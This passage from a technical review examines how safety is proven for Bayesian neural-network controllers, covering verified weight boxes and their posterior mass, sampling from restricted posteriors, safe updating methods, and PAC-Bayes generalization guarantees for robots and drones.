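Limiting the weights to a box, however narrow, cannot keep the state in the interval forever if the disturbance is normally distributed. Such noise has unbounded support, just like the weights, but its large draws cannot be discarded. From any state in the interval, the chance of leaving at the next step would be at least some fixed positive number, so the state would eventually leave with probability 1.

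Lechner's talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems* lists random controllers in random systems as future work. It also presents a method for proving that a random system with an ordinary controller reaches a target region with probability 1. This guarantees stability but does not rule out dangerous states along the way.

### How far the pendulum's equations are from a pendulum

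Lechner and colleagues replaced the sine function in the pendulum's equations with straight lines so that the solver could handle the equations. This makes gravity too weak in the model. At a lean of 0.5 radians, the sine is 0.48, but the straight-line version gives 0.32.

The difference changes which states a controller can recover from. With the sine restored and the other constants unchanged, full torque can hold the rod only up to a lean of 0.69 radians instead of 1. If the rod is at rest at a lean of 0.8 radians and the controller applies full torque, the rod starts to move back towards upright in the simplified system but falls further with the sine. An invariant that includes this state would be valid for the simplified pendulum but wrong for the more realistic one.

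A designer could avoid this problem by enclosing the sine between two piecewise linear functions and proving safety for every value between them. The proof would cover the sine itself, but the added uncertainty would probably shrink the box of safe weights.

Ordinary neural controllers have the same problem. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) start with a model of highway driving that is proven collision-free for unlimited time, and ask what that proof implies for a neural controller. They treat the gap between the model and the simulator as a separate issue.

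### Size and computation

Verification becomes much harder as the networks grow. To check whether the pendulum can leave a candidate set, the solver evaluates the controller once and the invariant network twice, for the current and next states. These evaluations involve 16 + 12 + 12 = 40 ReLU units, each active or inactive, so there are about a trillion combinations. The collision task involves 80 units, or about 10²⁴ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case each additional unit doubles the work.

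Even at this size, free solvers can handle only the two-variable system, according to the README by Lechner and colleagues, and the other tasks need Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi works with rounded numbers and accepts tiny violations of its constraints, so a fully rigorous proof would need a small safety margin or a separate check with exact arithmetic.

Lechner and colleagues suggest speeding up the solver with gradient-based methods, or training the controller to be easy to verify. Verifying a network that steers from camera images would still be hard, because the network may have thousands of hidden units and the proof would also need equations for how the images change as the car moves.

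## How much of the posterior is left after the weights are limited?

For the three fully random controllers, the boxes that Lechner and colleagues proved safe exclude almost the whole posterior. A sampled network lies in the box only if every one of its weights does. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean holds 95 per cent of one weight's probability, but the probability that all the weights fall within their ranges is much smaller.

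### The mass of a box

Suppose the posterior gives each of d weights an independent normal distribution, and the box extends k standard deviations either side of each mean. If Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k, each weight falls within its range with probability 2Φ(k) − 1, and the mass of the box is the product over all the weights:

mass = (2Φ(k) − 1)ᵈ

For the pendulum controller with a random output layer, d is 17 and the widest proven k is 2. The mass is 0.9545 to the power 17, or 0.45, so fewer than half of the sampled networks lie in the box. The mass falls very quickly as the number of weights grows.

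| Half-width k | 17 weights | 97 weights | 163 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Zeng and colleagues calculated the masses of the six earlier boxes. The smallest mass is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, for the fully random controller of the two-variable system, whose box extends only half a standard deviation.

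That figure fits 97 weights, although a controller with two inputs, sixteen hidden units and one output should have 65. With 65 weights, the mass would be 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The published networks probably split each input into a positive and a negative part, with a separate weight for each, which would add 32 weights to the first layer. The same split would give the fully random collision controller 163 weights, which also fits its published mass. Neither paper mentions the extra weights, so this is an inference from the numbers. The weight count makes little practical difference, since the box for the fully random pendulum controller holds about 9 in 10 million networks with 97 weights and 9 in 100,000 with 65.

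A box that keeps 95 per cent of the posterior needs a half-width of about 3.0 standard deviations for 17 weights, 3.5 for 97, 3.6 for 163 and only about 5.5 for a million. Proving the box safe is harder, because the proof must cover the case in which every weight is at its most harmful limit.

The earlier controller u = −θ, with sixteen equal hidden units, shows how extreme that case is. If only its output layer is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then at a lean of 0.5 radians 95 per cent of the sampled torques lie within about 0.22 of the mean. A box that keeps about 95 per cent of the networks lets the torque vary by 0.72 either way. This range is wider because the weights' deviations all add up in the worst case, while they mostly cancel in a random draw.

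### Limiting the actions first

Zeng and colleagues start from the actions instead. They work out which actions are safe in each state, and then look for weights that produce only those actions. Their method treats time as continuous and has three steps:

1. Simulate the system with the mean network and fit a polynomial p(x) to the network's actions.
2. Find the largest γ for which a single safety proof covers every action from p(x) − γ to p(x) + γ.
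3. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it.
4. Divide the state space into cells, and check that every network in the box keeps its action within the band in every cell.
5. Keep the box if it passes, repeat for up to 5,000 draws, and calculate the total mass of the boxes that remain.

The proof in step 2 is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. B must increase along the motion wherever it equals zero, so no run can cross zero to become unsafe. Zeng and colleagues look for a polynomial B by writing the conditions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The search may miss the widest possible band, but a narrower band is still safe.

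For example, suppose a state x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the action. Runs start within 0.5 of zero, and a state is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more. Let p(x) = −2x and B(x) = 0.81 − x², which is zero at x = ±0.9. If the action differs from p(x) by e, the state changes at the rate −x + e. It therefore moves inwards at 0.9 if e is below 0.9, and at −0.9 if e is above −0.9, so a band with γ = 0.8 is safe.

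Now let the controller be u = −w · x, where w has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its action differs from p(x) by |w − 2| · |x|. For all states within 1 of zero, that difference is at most 0.8 if w lies between 1.2 and 2.8, a range that holds 95.4 per cent of the posterior. But every weight above 1 is safe, and those weights hold 99.4 per cent of the posterior. A weight of 3 brings the state back to zero even faster, but it is excluded because its actions are too far from the polynomial.

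Step 4 also has to cover the states between the points the program evaluates. At the centre of each cell, the program bounds how far any network in the box can be from p(x). It then adds the most this difference could change between the centre and the edge of the cell. The cell passes if the total is at most γ. A poor polynomial fit uses up part of the band but cannot cause a false proof, because the check compares the sampled networks with the polynomial directly.

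### Why many boxes can cover more than one

A network falls outside the box around the mean if even one of its weights is out of range. With 97 weights and a half-width of 2.3 standard deviations, a typical draw has about two such weights. Many of these networks are still safe, for instance because one hidden unit compensates for another whose output is too weak. A box centred on one of these safe networks can therefore cover safe networks that the box around the mean misses.

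The table compares the masses that Zeng and colleagues report.

| Task and random weights | Earlier box | New box around the mean | All new boxes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system, output layer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Two-variable system, all layers | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum, output layer | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum, all layers | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
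| Collision avoidance, all layers | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.71 | 0.95 |

They also tested six nonlinear systems, from a simple car with two state variables to a seven-variable model of chemical oscillations in slime-mould cells. The box around the mean contained 0.54 to 0.84 of the posterior, and all the boxes together contained 0.95 to 0.98.

The last column of the table needs checking. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so a box of half-width k around a random draw has an average mass of (2Φ(k/√2) − 1)ᵈ. For the fully random two-variable controller, with k = 2.3 and d = 97, this is 0.000024. Even if all 5,000 boxes passed and none overlapped, they would hold only about 0.12 of the posterior mass on average. Adding the box around the mean gives 0.24, far below the reported 0.90.

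The paper does not give the size of the boxes around the draws, so they may have been wider. Alternatively, the program may contain an error. Its step for removing overlaps is based on the 2020 method for bounding output safety, and Batten and colleagues found that the published program for that method greatly overstated the total mass of its boxes.

The masses of single boxes are easier to check, and the formula reproduces most of them, except those of the new boxes for collision avoidance. Their masses of 0.99 and 0.71 fit a controller with one output, but the published controller has three. Counting all three outputs would reduce the masses to 0.97 and 0.64, which are still large improvements on the earlier boxes.

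### What the proof assumes

Zeng and colleagues assume a controller with one output and a system that polynomials describe exactly. They suggest handling other systems by bounding their equations above and below with polynomials. The proof also stops applying once the car leaves the region that the program divided into cells, even if the car has not reached an unsafe state by then.

The controller must also respond to the current state at every instant. If a digital controller holds its torque for 0.05 seconds, the state changes during that time, and the torque may end up outside the band for the new state.

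The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables, as it does in the earlier bounds for whole runs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the state space makes their method slow.

### How to draw from the restricted posterior

Lechner and colleagues propose rejection sampling: drawing from the posterior and discarding anything outside the box. If the program discards whole sets of weights, sampling the fully random pendulum controller takes about 1.1 million attempts for each accepted network. With the smallest box, it would take about 3 × 10⁴⁰.

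Because the weights are independent, redrawing only those that fall outside their ranges gives exactly the same distribution as redrawing all of them. This takes about 112 single-weight draws for the pendulum controller and 253 for the smallest box, so sampling from a single box is practical even when it holds very little of the posterior mass.

With many boxes, redrawing one weight at a time fails because the permitted range of each weight depends on the others. If the boxes do not overlap, the program can instead choose a box with probability proportional to its mass and then draw each weight within that box. It can also return to drawing whole sets of weights and discarding those that fall outside every box. At a total mass of 0.82, this takes only 1.2 attempts on average, although each attempt may require checking thousands of boxes.

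### Does the remaining spread still express ignorance?

The controller loses less spread than the probability mass of a box suggests. Cutting off a normal distribution at two standard deviations on either side of the mean leaves 88 per cent of its standard deviation, while cutting it off at 1.5 leaves 74 per cent and at 0.5 only 28 per cent. The box for the fully random pendulum controller excludes all but about one network in a million, yet each weight keeps about three quarters of its spread. A typical excluded network has about thirteen of its 97 weights outside their ranges, most of them not far outside.

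If only the output layer is random, limiting the weights reduces the torque's standard deviation by the same factor in every state. An alarm based on disagreement would then need a lower threshold but would still rank the states in the same order.

The meaning of the remaining spread is less clear. Cutting off the posterior at the edges of the box gives the same result as cutting off the prior there, which amounts to assuming from the start that the right weights are inside. That assumption could be partly justified. If the demonstrator never drops the rod, for example, weights that would drop it cannot describe the demonstrator correctly. But the box also excludes many safe networks because the solver found no proof that covered them. A faster solver might prove a wider box safe and so increase the controller's apparent uncertainty, even with the same data.

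### Why not deploy the mean network?

The mean network lies at the centre of the box, so a proof for the box also covers it. A proof for the mean network alone would be easier. A designer who only wants a safe controller could therefore run the mean network and ignore the other weights. The designer could also keep the disagreement alarm and draw the networks it compares from the full posterior, since those networks would never control the system.

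Averaging the actions of several networks from the box is also safe if the controller has one output, because some network in the box then produces the average action, and the proof covers that network.

Zeng and colleagues' definition of safe actions covers any continuous controller that stays within their band. A designer could instead sample networks from the whole posterior and clip any action outside the band to its nearest edge. This requires no limit on the weights, only a polynomial that the controller can evaluate while running.

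The main argument for keeping a set of safe weights is that it lets the controller keep learning. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) note in their slides that exploration in reinforcement learning requires random actions, which the mean network alone does not provide.

### Exploring inside the box

In their 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues sketch an algorithm that uses safe weight sets during learning. It finds a safe box around the current mean weights and collects runs using networks drawn from that box. It then updates the means to increase the reward, moves any mean that has left the box back to the nearest edge, and looks for a new box around the result. They report no experiment with this algorithm.

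The updated mean network is safe because it lies in the old box, but a new box around it may include unsafe weights. In the earlier system x(t+1) = (1.1 − w) · x(t), every weight from 0.1 to 2.1 is safe, and the box around the mean of 0.6 runs from 0.1 to 1.1. If learning moves the mean up to 1.1, the next box can be twice as wide. If it moves the mean down to 0.1, the controller is still safe, but any box centred there would include unsafe weights below 0.1, so exploration around the new mean has to stop. The program could keep exploring by drawing from the old box.

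Repeated verification would also be slow. The search for the fully random pendulum controller took 877 seconds with bootstrapping, so 1,000 updates would take about ten days if each search took that long. The proof also requires exact equations, and a designer who has them can often train in simulation, where falls do no damage. Safe exploration is more useful when something else is unknown, such as how passengers will rate the car's driving.

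Safe exploration does not require a posterior, because weights drawn uniformly from the box would be just as safe as weights drawn from a normal distribution. The posterior could help by directing exploration towards the weights that the data constrain least. But the networks of Lechner and colleagues seem to have the same standard deviation for every weight, so their posterior would not show which weights those are.

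### Updating inside a proven region

Verifying a region once and keeping all later updates inside it avoids most of the repeated work. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for an ordinary network that has learned one task safely and must now learn another. The designer supplies a rule that marks the unsafe actions in each state of the old task. The program then looks for the largest box of weights in which every network's preferred action is safe in every state where some action is unsafe. During training on the new task, it clips the weights to this box after each update.

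The proof uses a condition on the probabilities that the network assigns to its actions. If two actions are safe in some state and their combined probability is above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3. The network's preferred action must then be safe. This box can have a different width for each weight, unlike the boxes of Lechner and colleagues, so it can extend further along weights that matter less for safety.

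Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The holes are in different places in the old and new tasks. They compared the method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important in the old task. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

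| Training on the new task | Risky states of the old task handled safely (%) | Safe runs in the old task (%) | Success in the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88 | 10 | 100 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94 | 60 | 100 |
| Clipped to the proven box | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Here the restriction did not reduce performance in the new task, except for a slight drop on the largest grid, which was eight by eight. In a second game, about collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, the clipped network acted safely in all the risky states of the old task, compared with 93 per cent for each of the other methods. It also scored as well as the unrestricted network in the new task.

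These results counter part of the argument for clipping actions instead of weights. Anisimov and colleagues argue that a filter on the actions can hide that the network has forgotten how to behave safely, whereas keeping the weights inside a box proven safe prevents the forgetting. However, the guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may still fall through a hole while learning the new task. The guarantee also assumes that the controller always takes its preferred action, so it does not cover random exploration. The method also has to list every risky state, which is possible for a small grid but not for a pendulum with continuously varying angles.

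### Updating without a proven region

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, handle continuous states by testing safety on a finite set of states or runs. They start with a simple controller that is known to be safe, and add a neural network whose output is initially zero. Each safety measure g must stay at or below zero. For a change Δ in the weights, they assume that

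g(new weights) ≤ g(old weights) + slope · Δ + (ℓ/2) · |Δ|²

where ℓ limits how sharply the measure can curve. Suppose g is −0.2, the slope along the proposed update is 0.5 and ℓ is 2. The largest permitted step in that direction is then about 0.26. The program estimates the slopes from recent updates, and looks for the combination of those updates that is closest to the step it wanted to take. If a test shows that the result is unsafe, it increases ℓ and tries again.

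In one experiment, the network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert that pushed a mass along a line and failed to bring it to rest from many starting states. The learned controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still stop the mass from the states the original safe controller could handle. In another experiment, a network learned to fit a target curve that exceeded a permitted limit. With the projection, the network's output stayed within the limit, while the output of a network trained with a penalty for violations did not.

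The guarantee is weaker than a proof for a box because it covers only the states and runs that the program tests, and because Cao and colleagues estimate ℓ from samples, which they do because they cannot calculate it exactly. They also describe the method as conservative, since the projection can combine earlier updates but cannot find a new direction that is both safe and useful.

### Verification of Bayesian controllers since 2023

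Neither of these update methods uses a distribution over the weights. Anisimov and colleagues credit research on Bayesian networks with introducing proofs about whole regions of weights, but their own method needs only the region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for several kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, but its comparison table has no entry for Bayesian controllers. Zeng and colleagues' method seems to remain the most recent for proving sure safety for such controllers, and its largest reported masses still need an independent check.

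## Can a distribution over controllers carry guarantees to new environments?

The proofs about weight sets cover one system with known equations. Nobody can write such equations for every mug a robot might have to grasp, but a designer can often collect examples. PAC-Bayes control (PAC means "probably approximately correct") uses the examples to bound the average loss of a distribution over controllers in new environments from the same source. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar's *PAC-Bayes Control* (2020) gives the fullest account of the method, which first appeared in a 2018 conference paper.

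### The theorem

An environment is everything outside the controller that varies between runs, such as the layout of obstacles or the object to grasp. For the pendulum, it could be the rod's mass and starting lean. Environments come from a distribution D, which the designer doesn't need to know. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

The designer fixes a prior P₀ over the weights, collects N environments drawn independently from D, and then chooses a posterior P in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

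C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

- C_D(P) is the expected cost in a new environment with a controller drawn from P.
- C_S(P) is the average cost in the N training environments, also averaged over draws from P.
- KL(P ‖ P₀) is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.
- δ limits the chance of collecting such unrepresentative environments that the bound is false.

With N = 1,000, KL = 20 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is about 0.12. If the sampled controllers fail in 5 per cent of training runs, they should fail in at most 17 per cent of new runs.

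The cost depends on what happens in the run, so the bound takes account of the dynamics and the safety limit, while a likelihood based on demonstrations leaves both out. But N is the number of environments, so ten thousand recordings of one light rod count as only one.

### Why the prior can be wrong

Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) set out the argument for a related bound in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*. For any controller fixed in advance, a large gap between its average cost in the sample and its true expected cost is exponentially unlikely. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, this remains true on average over controllers drawn from the prior. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that the sample is badly misleading.

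The last step moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function g of the weights,

E_P[g] ≤ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln E_P₀[exp(g)]

This inequality holds for any two distributions, so the prior need not describe the right weights and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. A bad prior makes the bound larger but still valid. But the bound can fail if the designer adjusts the prior after looking at the same N environments.

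A finite list of controllers makes the KL term easier to interpret. If the prior gives 50 controllers equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. Dividing δ by 50, to allow for the chosen controller having done best by chance, adds the same amount to the logarithm.

### The cost of a narrow prior

Suppose a weight's posterior has a mean of 0.3 and the same standard deviation as a prior centred on zero. The weight adds 0.3²/(2 · 0.1²) = 4.5 to the KL divergence if that standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.045 if it is 1. Twenty such weights add 90 or 0.9 respectively, so with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the amount added to the training cost is 0.22 or 0.07.

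A very wide prior also weakens the guarantee if the controller needs precise weights. The table uses the earlier pendulum controller u = −θ, with 65 weights and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for each.

| Prior standard deviation | KL from moving the means | KL from narrowing the spread | Added to the training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.27 | 27 | 37 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 118 | 0.25 |

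The best width lies between the extremes. A designer may try several widths, as long as δ is divided among them. Trying 20 widths adds only 3 to the numerator.

### Centring the prior on a trained controller

A better remedy is to train a controller on separate data and centre the prior on its weights. If one of those weights is 0.25 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the posterior mean to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the KL divergence, compared with 4.5 for a prior centred at zero. A narrow prior then helps, because the posterior can be narrow without moving far from it.

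Data used to build the prior cannot also count towards N, but using some of the data this way can still tighten the guarantee. Suppose a designer with 1,000 environments uses half of them to build the prior, and the KL divergence falls from 200 to 5. The amount added to the training cost falls from 0.32 to 0.12, even though N is only 500.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, built the prior from human demonstrations in a simulator. They trained a network that takes an observation and five or ten random numbers, so that different numbers give different ways of doing the task. They then froze the network and used new environments to fit a mean-field Gaussian over those numbers. Because the distribution is over these few numbers instead of the weights, the KL divergence stays manageable for a large network.

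In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) show how much the prior can matter. They trained controllers with about 900 parameters to steer two simulated robots through a narrow passage. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the bound on the cost stayed above 1 with up to 128 training runs, even though the cost cannot exceed 1. When they used part of the data to learn the prior, the bound fell below 1 with only four runs. This is still a weak guarantee, because with four runs and δ = 0.1 the bound would add at least 0.54 to the training cost even if the KL term were zero.

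### Guaranteed and measured success

The table compares the guarantees, all at 99 per cent confidence, with success rates in new simulated environments. The first five rows come from Majumdar and colleagues and the rest from Ren and colleagues.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success (%) | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 controllers | 100 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
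| Avoiding obstacles, 50 controllers | 1,000 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 controllers | 10,000 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| Avoiding obstacles, ten continuous weights | 100 | 77.6 | 92.5 |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0 | 98.4 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1 | 86.4 |
| Crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 74.1 | 79.9 |

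In the obstacle task, using more environments mainly improved the guarantee and barely changed the controllers' actual success. With 100 environments, the controller with continuous weights performed slightly better than the list of 50 controllers but had a weaker guarantee.

The first grasping network had a prior much like those in the weight-set experiments, with means near zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. This prior favoured grasps near the object's estimated centre, because an output of zero placed the gripper there. Training the same network without the KL term reduced its success rate on new objects from 82 to 78 per cent.

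### From simulation to hardware

Majumdar and colleagues also trained a controller for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. With so few flights, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system supplied simulated distance readings.

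Ren and colleagues moved their controllers to a real robot arm without further training. The arm picked up 74 of 75 mugs across three sets of trials. In the easy pushing task, it succeeded with 12, 13 and 14 of 15 boxes. The first two results fall below the guaranteed 88.8 per cent, though the theorem covers only new simulated boxes. The researchers suspect that imperfect camera images and small differences in the dynamics caused the shortfall. It could also be chance, since a controller with a true success rate of 88.8 per cent would succeed with 12 or fewer of 15 boxes about 23 per cent of the time.

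*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) addresses the shortage of real examples by combining a small set of real environments with many from a generative model, which may be inaccurate. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) extends the approach to drones that steer by an onboard depth camera and to a four-legged robot on rough ground.

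### Two similar training objectives

A common form of the PAC-Bayes objective replaces the negative log-likelihood of variational inference with the average cost of complete runs, multiplied by a constant λ:

KL(P ‖ P₀) + λ · C_S(P)

This matches the earlier objective for controllers trained by reward, with low cost in place of high reward. The best posterior is proportional to P₀(w) · exp(−λ · C_S(w)), where C_S(w) is the average training cost of the controller with weights w.

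Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues set λ to √(8N ln(1/δ)) for costs between 0 and 1, which minimises a simplified version of their bound. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, λ is 192. If the designer raises δ to 0.1, λ falls to 136 and the posterior generally widens, although the data are the same. The posterior's spread therefore does not measure ignorance, as was also the case with the reward objective.

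In variational inference, a wrong weight on the KL term changes what the posterior's spread means. A poor weight in PAC-Bayes control can only loosen the bound or make the controller worse, because the theorem holds for any posterior.

Majumdar and colleagues optimise the posterior much as Bayes by Backprop does. A collision cost of 0 or 1 gives no useful gradient, so they train on the distance to the nearest obstacle, then use actual collisions to compute the final bound. For the ten-weight controller, they estimate the training cost from 30,000 draws and include the sampling error in the guarantee.

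### Single controllers and unlimited costs

The original theorem bounds the expected cost averaged over controllers, but a manufacturer may draw one controller and install it in every robot. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues bound the expected cost of that one controller. They replace the KL divergence with ln(P(w)/P₀(w)), the log density ratio at the drawn weights w, and δ becomes the probability that the bound fails over the random draw of both the data and the controller.

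Their controllers also have a structure that keeps the closed loop stable whatever the weights are, so the tails of the distribution do not need to be cut off. This guarantee requires known dynamics and disturbances that eventually die away, and it does not prevent collisions. Controllers trained only to minimise the average cost of 32 runs collided in about 5 per cent of test runs, while those drawn from the PAC-Bayes posteriors collided in less than 1 per cent. However, the simplified bound assumes exact draws from the best posterior, whereas the experiments used approximations.

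Many control costs have no upper limit, because the state can grow indefinitely. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues compress such costs with a tanh function. Luo and colleagues instead prove a bound for the original quadratic cost, for linear systems whose parameters vary from one copy to the next. In their tests, the learned controllers did about as well as an optimal controller that knew the system.

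Their guarantee can be extremely loose because it adds the largest possible effect of the system to the largest possible effect of the controller, even when the two cancel. Suppose the earlier system, x(t+1) = (1.1 − w) · x(t), has w fixed at 0.6 and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Apart from the noise, the state halves at each step, but the bound allows for growth by a factor of 1.7. For ten steps from zero, with equal weights on state and action and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 10,000, while the expected cost is about 0.17. Luo and colleagues replace the theoretical constant with an estimate based on observed costs during training, which gives a practical objective but not a guarantee.

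### Is the bound better than a test?

Some of the bound's looseness comes from the square root. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) derive tighter formulas in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. In the example with a training cost of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 20, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.17, one of the new formulas gives 0.13, and solving the original inequality numerically gives 0.12. Majumdar and colleagues already used the numerical solution for their final bounds, so the new formulas would help mainly during training.

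A harder problem is that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data, as García-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that on difficult tasks a data-dependent prior can reduce the method to a train-test split, because the posterior hardly moves from the prior.

The robot results only partly support this criticism. Fine-tuning raised success with the mugs from 83.3 to 98.4 per cent, so the posterior performed much better than its prior. But the test on 500 further mug environments, with 492 successes, alone guarantees about 96.5 per cent success at the same confidence, compared with the theorem's 93.0 per cent.

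An advantage of PAC-Bayes is that a designer can use every environment drawn after the prior is fixed for both training and certification. With 1,000 environments, the designer could instead train on 500 and test on the other 500. The general formula for simulated runs then gives a margin of 0.073 at 99 per cent confidence. The square-root bound on all 1,000 gives a smaller margin only if the KL divergence is below about 2, although training on twice as many environments may produce a better controller.

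In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that complexity should not be measured in the weights. They found that the features a network learns are much less sensitive to noise in the weights than its final linear layer is. Their alternative measures how well the nearest examples in feature space predict the right label, and how often the network agrees with that prediction. It came within 8 percentage points of the test error on a standard set of small photographs, without a KL term. The method is for classifiers. Extending it to a controller would require a way to predict the outcome of a whole run, in which each action changes what the controller sees next.

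### What the average leaves out

A robot with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 5 per cent could still fail every time in one home out of twenty, and the guarantee can't be used to predict which home. The guarantee also covers only the length of the training runs, which was five seconds for the drone.

The guarantee applies to controllers that keep one draw of weights for the whole run. If the controller draws new weights at every step, applying the theorem directly requires counting the KL divergence once per step. Over 100 steps, a divergence of 20 becomes 2,000, and the amount added to the training cost rises from 0.12 to 1.0, which makes the bound useless.

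Certifying that disasters are rare requires far more data. Even with no failures in training, certifying a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 30,000 environments if the KL divergence is 20 and δ is 0.01. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 34 million environments. Compressing the cost can also hide how bad a disaster is. If the tanh function has a scale of 1, costs of 3 and 300 become 0.995 and 1.000, so training penalizes the second almost no more than the first.

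New environments must also come from the same distribution as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues relax this condition by assuming a limit on the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. In their test, the new obstacles tended to be larger. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate for any change within the limit was 80.3 per cent, while the measured rate on the larger obstacles was about 92 per cent. Training directly on those obstacles would have given a guarantee of 89 per cent.

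The designer has to know in advance a limit on the divergence between the training and new distributions of environments, and for some changes no finite limit exists. For example, if none of the training environments could have contained a glass wall, even a small chance of meeting one in the new environments makes the divergence infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee.
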